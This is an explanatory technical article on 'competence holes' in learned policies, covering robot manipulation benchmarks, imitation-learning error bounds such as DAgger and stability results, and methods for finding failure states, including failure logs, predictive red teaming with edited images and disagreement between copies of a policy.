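# Competence holes in learned policies and whether targeted synthetic data can fill them

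## What a competence hole is

A competence hole is a set of situations in which a trained system fails, although it does well nearly everywhere else and a competent actor could succeed from the same point. The term is not standard; roboticists tend to write about failure states or missing recovery behaviour. Competence holes occur in robots, self-driving cars, language-model agents and game-playing programs that learn what to do from data. An obvious repair is to generate data for those situations, add it to the training set and retrain the system. This may not work, or it may break something that worked before, so both possibilities have to be tested.

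Robot manipulation provides a clear example. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from robot-arm policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In one run, the gripper misses a black bowl, and the arm moves on to the plate empty instead of going back for the bowl, as a person would. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies tested, completed 97.1% of the standard tasks but only 20.8% of those that began after something had gone wrong. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in pick-and-place tasks: after a failed grasp, the policy may go on to the transport stage when it should try again.

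### Policies, states and coverage

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A state is the situation the policy faces at one step, such as a board position, a robot scene, or the history of an agent's session so far. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual notation, in which the policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s, and a trajectory (or rollout) is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

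A policy's actions help determine which states come next, so two policies working on the same task will generally see different states. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents, where the teacher that produced the training examples and the student that learns from them see different distributions of states. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters when it acts for itself is called covariate shift.

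Coverage means how often, and in how much variety, the training data contains a given kind of state. There is more than one way to put a number on it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, compare how often the learner visits a state with how often the expert did, as the ratio

$$P_{\text{learner}}(s) \, / \, P_{\text{expert}}(s).$$

A ratio near 1 means the learner has examples roughly in proportion to its need. A large ratio means it often reaches states the expert seldom visited, and the ratio is infinite where the expert never went. *RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a state-action pair by its average similarity to the examples in the demonstrations. Computing this score directly for camera images is intractable, so *RESample* trains a neural network to estimate it.

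The similarity score depends only on what the data contains, while the ratio also depends on which states the policy visits. A state with almost no support in the data can still be harmless because the policy never reaches it.

### Three ways of training

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning applied to an expert's actions. Each training example pairs a recorded state with the action the expert took in it, and training adjusts the policy to make those actions as probable as possible. This is classification when the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, and regression when it outputs continuous motor commands. The robot policies above learned mainly this way. Most of them are vision-language-action models, which are networks pretrained on images and text that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

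In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. Peng and colleagues combine this with imitation learning. They first clone a policy for approaching and grasping objects, then let a copy of it practise from states that follow a failed grasp. The copy makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt scores 1 if a test lift shows that the gripper holds the object and 0 if not. The policy learns from the difference between each attempt's score and the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, so the method needs at least an occasional success inside the hole to start filling it.

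In self-play, a policy learns a game by playing against itself, without expert demonstrations. Training usually uses reinforcement learning, and the opponent improves along with the policy. The policy's choices determine which positions it trains on, so it seldom revisits a line of play it rates as bad, even if the rating is wrong.

### Four conditions

A state lies in a competence hole of a policy if the policy can reach that state in operation and usually fails from there, even though some actor could still succeed from it and the policy usually succeeds from the task's ordinary states.

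Liu and colleagues formalize part of this. They write G(s, l) = 1 when state s satisfies the instruction l. A failure state $s_f$ has G($s_f$, l) = 0, and it counts as recoverable if some recovery policy leads from it to a final state $s_T$ with G($s_T$, l) = 1. They also require that the robot's own action caused the failure state and that simply carrying on would not finish the task. Their definition doesn't require the policy to perform well elsewhere, which is sensible for a benchmark that has to rank weak policies too, but too loose to define a competence hole.

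Each condition excludes some cases. For example, if the bowl has rolled off the table and out of the arm's reach, no policy or human operator could succeed, and no training data would change that. When Xue and colleagues let a policy explore, some deviations end in irreversible failures from which the policy can learn nothing, so their method keeps only runs that later return to behaviour supported by the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that success was possible, because four people steered the simulated arm by hand and recorded successful recoveries from 413 of the failure scenarios.

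A generally weak policy does not have a competence hole, because a hole requires competence around it. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a low-cost physical robot arm. One of them, a cloned policy named ACT, had to put a pink block on a plate and clear away the others. It succeeded in 0 of 20 trials and recovered from 0 of the 7 failures that offered a chance of recovery. The results for π0.5, the best policy in the study, do not show a hole either. It moved a pen from left to right in 19 of 20 trials but recovered from only about 31% of its failures across all four tasks. That low recovery rate comes from the tasks it was worse at, since the pen task contributed only one of the 26 recovery opportunities, and π0.5 recovered in that case.

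A policy's failures don't need repair if they occur only in states that never arise. For example, a simulator can start a scene with a bowl hanging in mid-air, and a policy may well respond with nonsense. In real test sets, it is less clear which states a policy would reach. *LIBERO-Recover* takes its failure states from the runs of several policies and presents them to every policy under test, so OpenVLA-OFT might not have reached some of them by itself. Half of the trials also begin with the gripper fully closed, which seldom happens in standard LIBERO runs. The gap between the two success rates is too big to dismiss for these reasons, but it is only a loose measure of OpenVLA-OFT's own holes.

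The remaining condition is that the policy fails, which distinguishes a hole from a merely unfamiliar situation. If a cup stands two centimetres from its usual place and the arm still picks it up, the policy has generalised, however thin the coverage was. Low coverage is therefore only a reason to suspect a hole. The word "usually" also leaves a threshold unstated. Depending on where that threshold is set, a policy that recovers from four missed grasps in ten has a shallow hole or none at all.

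### Deviations and rare situations

Policies get into holes by two routes. One is through deviations, which are states that the policy reaches through its own small errors, such as the missed bowl. Spencer and colleagues give an example from driving. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a cloned policy learns that the previous action almost always predicts the current one. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, and it brakes again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same mechanism in manipulation, where a slightly misaligned grasp is enough to produce observations absent from the demonstrations.

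A rare situation is a scene or position that seldom occurs, whatever the policy does. Examples are a mattress on the motorway and a cyclic position in Go, in which a chain of stones forms a ring. The policy may have reached the situation without making any error. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes roughly this distinction when it notes that feedback from fresh observations helps a robot respond to deviations but does not ensure that its demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation.

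The distinction matters mostly for repair. An engineer can collect deviations just by running the policy, because it produces them on its own. Rare situations may not appear in a million ordinary runs, so someone has to search for them or build them. Deviations also call for recovery data, which starts in a bad or unfamiliar state and shows how to get back on course, while a rare situation may only need examples of the right action in an unusual scene.

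The boundary is not sharp. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a bowl blocks the arm's path to a wine bottle, and the arm has to move the bowl before it can follow the instruction. This state is a deviation because it came from a failed run, but the arm needs much the same skill as it would if the bowl had been in the way from the start.

### What counts as synthetic

Targeted synthetic data consists of training examples generated for selected states by a simulator, a model, a script or self-play from chosen starting positions. It does not include recordings of ordinary operation. For example, Peng and colleagues put the simulated arm into a pose from early in the transport stage and leave the object where it was. This reproduces the state after a failed grasp without waiting for a grasp to fail.

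The generator can also be a learned model of the world. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea through Dyna-Q, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm. Dyna-Q uses each real step to update its estimate of each action's value and to improve a model of how the environment responds. It then updates its value estimates further using steps that the model generates. The textbook also warns that a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, so that it earns high reward in the model but may fail badly in reality.

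Real corrective data comes from people. *RaC* (2025), for example, treats recovery as a skill to learn from human demonstrations, so people record recoveries and corrections alongside complete runs of the task. Collecting such data takes a lot of work, which is the main reason to want a synthetic substitute. According to *EgoRecovery* (2026), each robot episode requires someone to stage the failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the hardware.

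It is also why human data can serve only as a comparison. If a policy improves after people have shown it how to recover, then the right examples can fill the hole, but we still don't know whether a generator could have produced them. The recovery data in *LIBERO-Recover* counts as human data because people chose every movement, even though the scenes are simulated. A failure with human data is perhaps more informative, since it is hard to see why machine-made corrections of the same kind would do better.

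Some work falls in between. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) combines human and synthetic data. It starts from moments when a person took over from the robot, then adds computed noise to produce neighbouring states, with new action labels that lead back to what the person did. *FailSafe* (2025) is borderline for a different reason. A simulator generates its failures and recoveries automatically, so the data is clearly synthetic, but *FailSafe* uses it to train a second model, which takes control of the arm every ten steps to look for failures. This second model compensates for the hole in the original policy, which remains.

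### The claim to test

The case for targeted synthetic data rests on two claims, that the policy's behaviour improves in the targeted states and that its performance elsewhere holds. Neither claim implies the other. A policy that responded to every scene by grasping again would handle missed grasps very well but would never deliver a bowl to a plate. Its nominal performance, meaning performance on the ordinary states for which it was built, would collapse. A loss that the repair causes outside the targeted states is called a regression elsewhere. An overall average can also hide a successful repair. If a hole comes up in one run out of a hundred, a perfect repair raises the average success rate by at most one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary test noise.

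How a policy is tested matters as much as where it is tested. An open-loop test scores the policy's predictions on recorded states, while in a closed-loop test the policy's own actions determine the states it meets next. *Physical AI* states that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. Only a closed-loop test can show that a repaired policy finishes the task.

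More data of any kind often helps, so a convincing study needs a control with the same amount of untargeted data. Xue and colleagues ran one on LIBERO's spatial tasks. Their base policy succeeded in 68.5% of trials. Adding untargeted runs of the policy raised this to 74.8%, and adding an equal share of targeted recovery data instead raised it to 76.5%. By these figures, most of the gain came without targeting. The paper's main comparison lists 89.0% on the same tasks for what appears to be the same policy trained with targeted data, so the benefit of targeting may be larger than the control suggests. All of these are success rates over whole tasks, so they don't measure how often the retrained policy recovers after a failed grasp.

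## Why training leaves some states unlearned

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a driving policy learns from a million recorded examples, and one in 100,000 shows debris on the road. Those ten examples may well be consecutive frames from a single recording, in which case the training data covers only one encounter with debris.

Training lowers the average loss, which measures how far the policy's outputs are from the expert's across all the examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 examples contain debris, and the loss is 5 on each of these and 0.1 on each ordinary example. The debris examples then contribute 10 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005 to the average, and halving their loss lowers the average by 0.000025. Reducing the loss on ordinary examples by 0.025% lowers it by the same amount. Training also processes the data in small batches, and with 256 examples per batch, only about one batch in 390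 contains any debris.

A large network can memorise ten examples of debris on the road but has difficulty with an eleventh scene where the debris is a different shape or lies in a different lane. Giving the ten examples more weight in training doesn't help much, because it adds no variety.

The problem is also hard to detect from average scores. A random test set of 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no debris, so a policy that always fails on debris will usually score the same as one that never does.

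Deviations are a worse case in one respect, since missed grasps are rare in an expert's demonstrations but can be common in operation.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, as long as it is in states the expert visited. A wrong action takes it somewhere the demonstrations never covered. Suppose also that it never finds its way back, and that every step from the mistake onwards costs 1. The policy gets through t steps without a mistake with probability $(1-e)^t$, so its expected cost over T steps is

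$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right] \;\approx\; e\,(1+2+\dots+T) \;\approx\; \frac{eT^2}{2}.$$

The approximation holds while eT is small. For T = 100 and e = 0.001, it gives an expected 5 steps off course, and the exact sum is about 4.9. Nearly one run in ten goes off course, and those that do are off course for about half their steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the exact sum to 18.8, almost four times as much.

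Now suppose the policy gets back on course within five steps. It makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average, and each puts it off course for five steps, so it spends about 0.5 steps per run off course. Doubling the task length only doubles this. Both policies choose the right action in 99.9% of the expert's states, so they score the same on an open-loop test of those states, although the policy that doesn't recover spends ten times as many steps off course.

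Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general version. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* for the expert. Let ε be the average probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the expert's own states. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

This bound is twice the estimate above because ε is an average over the steps, and all the errors could come at the first one. With the same numbers, such a policy would err there in one run out of ten and lose all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10 steps, which is exactly T²ε. Improving the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the task or the policy.

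### Training on the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run this policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
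4. Add the new examples to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole set and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions during the runs, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

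The gain in theory comes from measuring the error in a different place. If ε is the policy's error rate in the states that it visits itself, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where u is the recoverability constant: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 5 and the earlier numbers this comes to 0.5. DAgger gets within a constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, provided that some single policy can fit all the collected data with error ε. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the quadratic growth returns.

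The quantity u describes the task and the expert. An expert may recover from a missed grasp in five steps, while a cloned policy may never recover because the demonstrations never included those steps. So a task with a small u can still have competence holes.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering for a track that floats in space, and they measured how often the kart fell off. A policy trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart never fell off.

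In the Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes failed to jump, leaving Mario stuck against the obstacle, often permanently. More expert play didn't help, because the expert was never in that position. DAgger added such positions to the training set and reached an average distance of about 3,000 on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 long.

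These controls are good by the field's standards, because Ross and colleagues plotted every method against the total amount of training data, and extra expert play is untargeted data. A program supplied the Mario labels, so the experiment is arguably also an early success for targeted synthetic data. But it measured only overall play, so the gain would have hidden any regression elsewhere.

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state on request, which is expensive when the expert is a person. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method against compounding errors, and researchers have adapted it to language-model agents.

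### When expert data cannot be enough

In Mario, a policy can match the expert exactly because it only chooses which of four buttons to press. A robot arm's commands are continuous numbers, so a learned policy is nearly always slightly off. Whether these small errors matter depends on how the physical system responds to them.

Control theorists describe this through stability. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a strong version of it. Take two copies of a system with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

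$$\|x_t-x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

In a stable system, the effect of any push or wrong command fades by at least a fixed proportion per step. A marble in a bowl is stable in open loop, meaning that it behaves this way even when commands are carried out without checking the result. A broom balanced on a palm is not, because it falls unless the hand keeps moving. The broom and a skilled hand together are stable, which control theorists call closed-loop stability.

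Zhang and colleagues restate two lower bounds as their Theorem A. The proofs come from Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The stronger bound concerns systems like the broom. There is a family of such systems, all smooth and all stable under their experts, that defeats every learning algorithm given only expert trajectories. Whatever the algorithm, its error grows exponentially with the length of the task on at least one member of the family. In the original statement, the error in operation is at least a constant times

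$$\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,\,1\},$$

where ε_n is the error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. Leaving the constant aside, an error of 0.001 reaches the ceiling in ten steps.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why. The state x should stay at zero, but without correction it grows by a factor of, say, 1.2 per step, and in one version of the system it also flips sign each time. The expert knows which version it is in and keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations look the same in both. Then the learner slips to x = 0.01. No fixed proportional correction is safe in both versions. The correction that works in one makes the deviation grow by a factor of 2.4 per step in the other, reaching 0.8 after five steps.

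A cleverer learner could avoid failure in this small example by trying a push, watching which way x moves and correcting. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorem for arbitrary algorithms uses systems with many more dimensions, where such strategies are not enough.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound rules out any fix to the algorithm that leaves the distribution of demonstrations unchanged, so for these systems the data itself has to change. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path. One way to spread them is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording. They also stress that the lower bounds depend on the learner not knowing how the system responds to commands. An accurate simulator contains that knowledge, so the theorem is no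 objection to simulated recovery data and may even be an argument for it.

The other half of Theorem A covers systems that are stable even in open loop, like the marble. The error still grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, if the policy is smooth, looks only at the current state and adds the same kind of randomness everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues built such a system and trained a cloned policy on it. As training went on, the validation loss fell, but the policy performed worse when run. Random commands did better than any learned policy because the system damped their effects.

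For these stable systems, changing the policy can be enough. Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions at once and carry them out before taking a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth in error, because deviations shrink while a chunk runs. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) points to a different mechanism, because policies that act on delayed observations achieve the same theoretical reduction in compounding error without chunks.

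Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether small action errors grow or shrink in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, he added an error to one action, about as large as a trained policy's typical error, and tracked the resulting deviation over the following steps. In most states, the change in the deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay, and clearly stable states were rare. Letting the policy observe the state again at every step seldom turned growth into clear decay.

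These measurements weaken the case for relying on chunking alone, but the growth they show is also far below the worst case. For three of the tasks, the median growth rates in the demonstrations were between 0.009 and 0.017 per step on a logarithmic scale. At those rates, a deviation grows by a quarter to a half over 24 steps, whereas doubling at every step would multiply it by almost 17 million. Theorem A is a worst-case result. It proves that there are systems on which every algorithm fails, but not how many useful tasks resemble them. Goyal also found that growth tends to come early, so measurements over short windows overstate it.

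### When longer tasks need not cost more

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models train in the same way. With n demonstrations, a set Π of candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

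$$8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below a tenth of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof compares whole runs in which the expert and the learner start in the same state. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability p that they disagree somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R, so the expected loss of reward is at most pR. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces p in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are.

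This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which held the error per step fixed as the task grew. Here a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so the error per step falls to roughly p/T. Substituting p/T for e in eT²/2 gives pT/2, which is linear in T. If the run counts only as a success or a failure, the expected loss is at most p, regardless of T.

The result needs several assumptions:

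- The set of candidate policies contains the expert's policy.
- The same parameters serve every step, as they do in a neural network that runs repeatedly. If each step has its own separate policy, longer runs give no extra information about any one of them.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly.
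- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. For an expert that acts at random, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot in general improve on the linear growth. Consistent with their theory, when they cloned experts on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

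Simchowitz and colleagues say the argument fails for continuous actions because it requires a learner that can match the expert's action exactly with high probability. They give an example of a learner whose average error shrinks as 1/n but whose action is never exactly right. However, Foster and colleagues found no growth for the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, so the worst case evidently doesn't arise in every continuous task.

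The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the learner can represent the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when it can't, the misfit can grow in proportion to the length of the task, and that efficient changes to the training objective do little to reduce it in the worst case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks that the learner can only partly observe, in which behaviour cloning got markedly worse as tasks grew longer and DAgger's performance fell less. The paper suggests that such misfit, more than a shortage of samples, may be the main reason behaviour cloning does poorly on long tasks.

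That would also explain the results in the two video games. The kart policy was a linear function of a shrunken screen image, and the Mario policy had no access to the internal state its expert used. Neither could have copied its expert perfectly, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee did not apply.

Many practical problems probably lie between the two theories. Spencer and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" regime of moderately difficult tasks, in which behaviour cloning fails but correction is still feasible. Their methods assume that the learner can recover in a single step, which they concede is often a very strong requirement.

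Even where the optimistic bound holds, it limits only the average loss, so a policy could still fail every time in a rare situation.

### What reinforcement learning and self-play cover

A policy trained by reinforcement learning also visits the states that follow its own mistakes. If it tends to miss a grasp, it will miss during training too, and can learn what to do next. This removes much of the covariate shift that harms behaviour cloning. But the policy still visits only the states that its own behaviour reaches, and that set can shrink as the policy settles into one way of doing the task.

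Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how narrow training coverage can be. They used several reinforcement-learning algorithms to train 160 policies to control simulated walking robots. Each policy then had to take over partway through another policy's successful run. The other policy had succeeded from the same point, so success was possible.

On the humanoid robot, policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of the states where they took over from other PPO policies that differed only in their random training seed. For policies trained with another algorithm, SAC, the corresponding rates were 0.92% and 38.0%. The states visited by different policies hardly overlapped, and videos showed that each policy balanced in its own posture. Failure rates were far lower on a four-legged robot, which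 is much harder to tip over, at around 3.5% for PPO.

These failures count as competence holes only if something actually puts the policy in such a state. A policy that always runs alone may never reach another policy's postures, but one that takes over from a human driver can start in a state it never learned to handle, because the driver determines the car's state at the handover.

Lan and colleagues also found a partial fix, which was to sometimes restart a policy during training from states in its own earlier runs that it might no longer visit. For SAC, this cut the failure rate after a takeover by more than a factor of three in most settings. Ordinary performance did not suffer, and training needed no more simulator steps, so the gain didn't come from more data.

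Self-play has the same limit, because the opponent is usually a copy of the policy and avoids the same positions. An outside opponent may still be able to force the policy into them, as happened with cyclic groups in Go.

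## Finding the states where a policy fails

Researchers have to find a competence hole before they can generate data to fill it. How they search depends on whether they have recordings of past failures, pictures of ordinary scenes, a second copy of the policy, or a simulator that can run the policy thousands of times.

### Failure logs

A log of failed runs is the most direct evidence, because the policy reached those states by itself and failed in them. But a log may hold hundreds of videos, and an engineer has to work out what they have in common before deciding what data to generate. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, hand the sorting to general-purpose AI models. It takes three stages:

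1. A model that accepts images and text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives frames from the end of each failed run. The prompt tells it that the run ended in a collision and asks for a description and a likely cause.
2. A second model, o4-mini, reads all the causes together and proposes a set of named failure types, each with keywords and an estimated frequency. Small changes to the prompt can change the answer, so this stage runs with several prompts and a final query merges the lists.
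3. The second model assigns each run to a type, or marks it as an outlier.

The main test used a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. The method grouped 228 collisions into nine types. Thin objects such as chair legs accounted for 40–45% of the collisions, and plain surfaces such as white cabinets for another 20–25%. Earlier work on the same kind of robot had already identified walls and chairs as problems, which is some evidence that the types are real.

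Gupta and colleagues then picked out the parts of the building that matched each type, generated about 40,000 training samples there, and fine-tuned the policy on these and the original data. The share of runs ending in a collision fell from 46% to 18%.

The samples were synthetic. The robot drove through a simulated Stanford office, and a planning algorithm, not a person, computed the paths for it to imitate. The experiment is therefore evidence that synthetic data aimed at known failures can reduce them.

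Collisions fell from 23 to 9 across the 50 starting points in the test, which is unlikely to be chance. But comparing the policy before and after retraining doesn't separate the benefit of targeting the samples from the benefit of having 40,000 more. The original policy was also barely competent, since it collided in nearly half its runs, and the overall collision rate doesn't show whether some routes that used to be safe got worse. The figures also don't test whether naming the failure types helped. Collecting samples around the recorded collision sites, without sorting the collisions by type, might have worked just as well.

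The explanations behind the types may be unreliable. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, tested 16 models on diagnosing and correcting real robot-arm failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which explained the office collisions, scored 54.64% on closed questions, the best result of any general model, and 32.45% on open ones. Explaining why a robot hit a chair is probably easier than explaining a bad grasp, and the prompt already stated that a collision had occurred. An engineer sorting manipulation failures this way should still expect many of the causes to be wrong.

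A log also has to record which runs failed. Collisions are easy to detect automatically, but deciding whether a cup ended up in the right place takes judgement. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a model to make that judgement from images taken before and after each step of a task. Most of its failure examples were synthetic, made by disturbing successful runs in simulation or by pairing real images with instructions that no longer matched them. On three sets of real-world examples, the model judged 86%, 77% and 85% of the steps correctly. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. Pacaud and colleagues built the second set, where the training brought no gain, by letting a policy run on its own, so it is the closest of the three to an actual failure log.

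The greatest limitation of logs is that they contain only failures that have already happened. At a failure rate of 46%, collecting 228 collisions takes about 500 runs. With a policy that fails once in a hundred runs, it would take about 23,000 runs to collect as many, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

### Prediction without trials

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a Google DeepMind method meant to find a policy's weaknesses before any failure occurs. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. RoboART needs only the policy, its success rate in ordinary conditions, and pictures of ordinary scenes.

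An engineer first lists changes that might make the policy fail, such as blue lighting or a person standing near the table. The image generator Imagen 3 then edits pictures from the start of ordinary runs to show each change. It makes four versions of every picture. A vision-language model compares them with the original and keeps the best one, or discards all four if none shows the right change. The robot has one camera overhead and another on its wrist. The generator edits their pictures separately, so an added object may not appear in consistent positions in the two views.

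The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited scene is to the policy. Partway through its computation, the policy's network turns an observation o into a long list of numbers, called an embedding and written φ(o). RoboART compares this with the embeddings of ordinary scenes $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$s(o)=\min_i\left[1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right].$$

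The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so the score is 0 when the new embedding points in the same direction as a familiar one. In the experiments, the score was an average over the nearest 5 or 10 scenes, so it depends less on any single match. Because the embedding comes from the policy itself, a change that looks dramatic to a person can still score low if training has made the network insensitive to it.

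RoboART uses the policy's ordinary success rate to set the threshold for calling a scene anomalous. If the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs, the threshold is set to flag about 35% of a held-out set of ordinary scenes. With 100 such scenes, the threshold is the 66th smallest score, because 101 × 0.65 rounds up to 66. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of edited scenes that score at or below the threshold. If 90% of the scenes with a changed table score above it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

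This calibration only matches the share of scenes flagged to the share in which the policy fails. RoboART flags the 35% of ordinary scenes that are least familiar, but the policy may fail in a different 35%. RoboART's output is therefore a forecast of the failure rate under a given condition, such as blue light, rather than a prediction about any one scene.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They tested two grasping policies, each with an ordinary success rate of about 65%, under twelve changes to the scene. The average gap between predicted and measured success was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. They describe errors of this size as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials per condition. Noise alone should produce an average gap of no more than about 0.1, so their description is fair for the first policy but generous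 for the second. Deciding where to collect data depends on how the changes rank, and the forecasts ranked them fairly accurately for both policies, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match).

They then fine-tuned the policy whose performance they had predicted more accurately, using about 100 new demonstrations from each of the three conditions where they had predicted it would do worst: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. Success in these conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no demonstrations, and performance in ordinary conditions improved too. They recorded all the new demonstrations on the real robot and used the synthetic pictures only to help choose the conditions. They did not compare this with adding 300 demonstrations of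 ordinary scenes, so some of the gain may have come from extra data and training of any kind.

RoboART can only find changes that are visible in an image. A heavier object that looks the same gets the same score. RoboART also uses only the first frame of a run, so it is suitable for rare situations but useless for deviations that arise later, such as a missed grasp. Someone also has to think of each change beforehand. Majumdar and colleagues suggest gradually expanding the list around the changes with the worst forecasts, but leave this to future work.

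### Disagreement between copies of a policy

A policy can handle an unfamiliar scene if the training data still determines what to do in it. One way to check is to train two or more copies of the policy on the same data, each in a different order, and compare their actions in that scene. The copies learn much the same behaviour where the data contains plenty of relevant examples, but their actions differ where it contains few, because each copy extrapolates in its own way.

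This disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. It differs from variety in a single policy's actions. If half the demonstrators steered left around a box and half steered right, one policy's actions will vary a great deal, but two copies of the policy will agree because both have learned the same mixture.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, work out how to measure disagreement in flow-matching policies, a design that many recent robot models share. Such a policy starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of arm movements in small steps. Write s for the progress of this process, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movements, and $u_s(x)$ for the direction in which the policy moves a half-finished result x. For two policies with directions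 $u^1$ and $u^2$ in the same situation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\|^2\right]ds,$$

where $x_s$ is a half-finished result from the first policy. In practice, the detector adds up the squared differences at a handful of steps. The factor s/(1−s) gives more weight to disagreement late in the process.

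Training a large robot model from scratch twice would be very expensive, so Römer and colleagues start from one pretrained model and fine-tune it twice. Copies that share a starting point may also share mistakes. If both are confidently wrong in the same way, the score stays low and the hole goes unnoticed.

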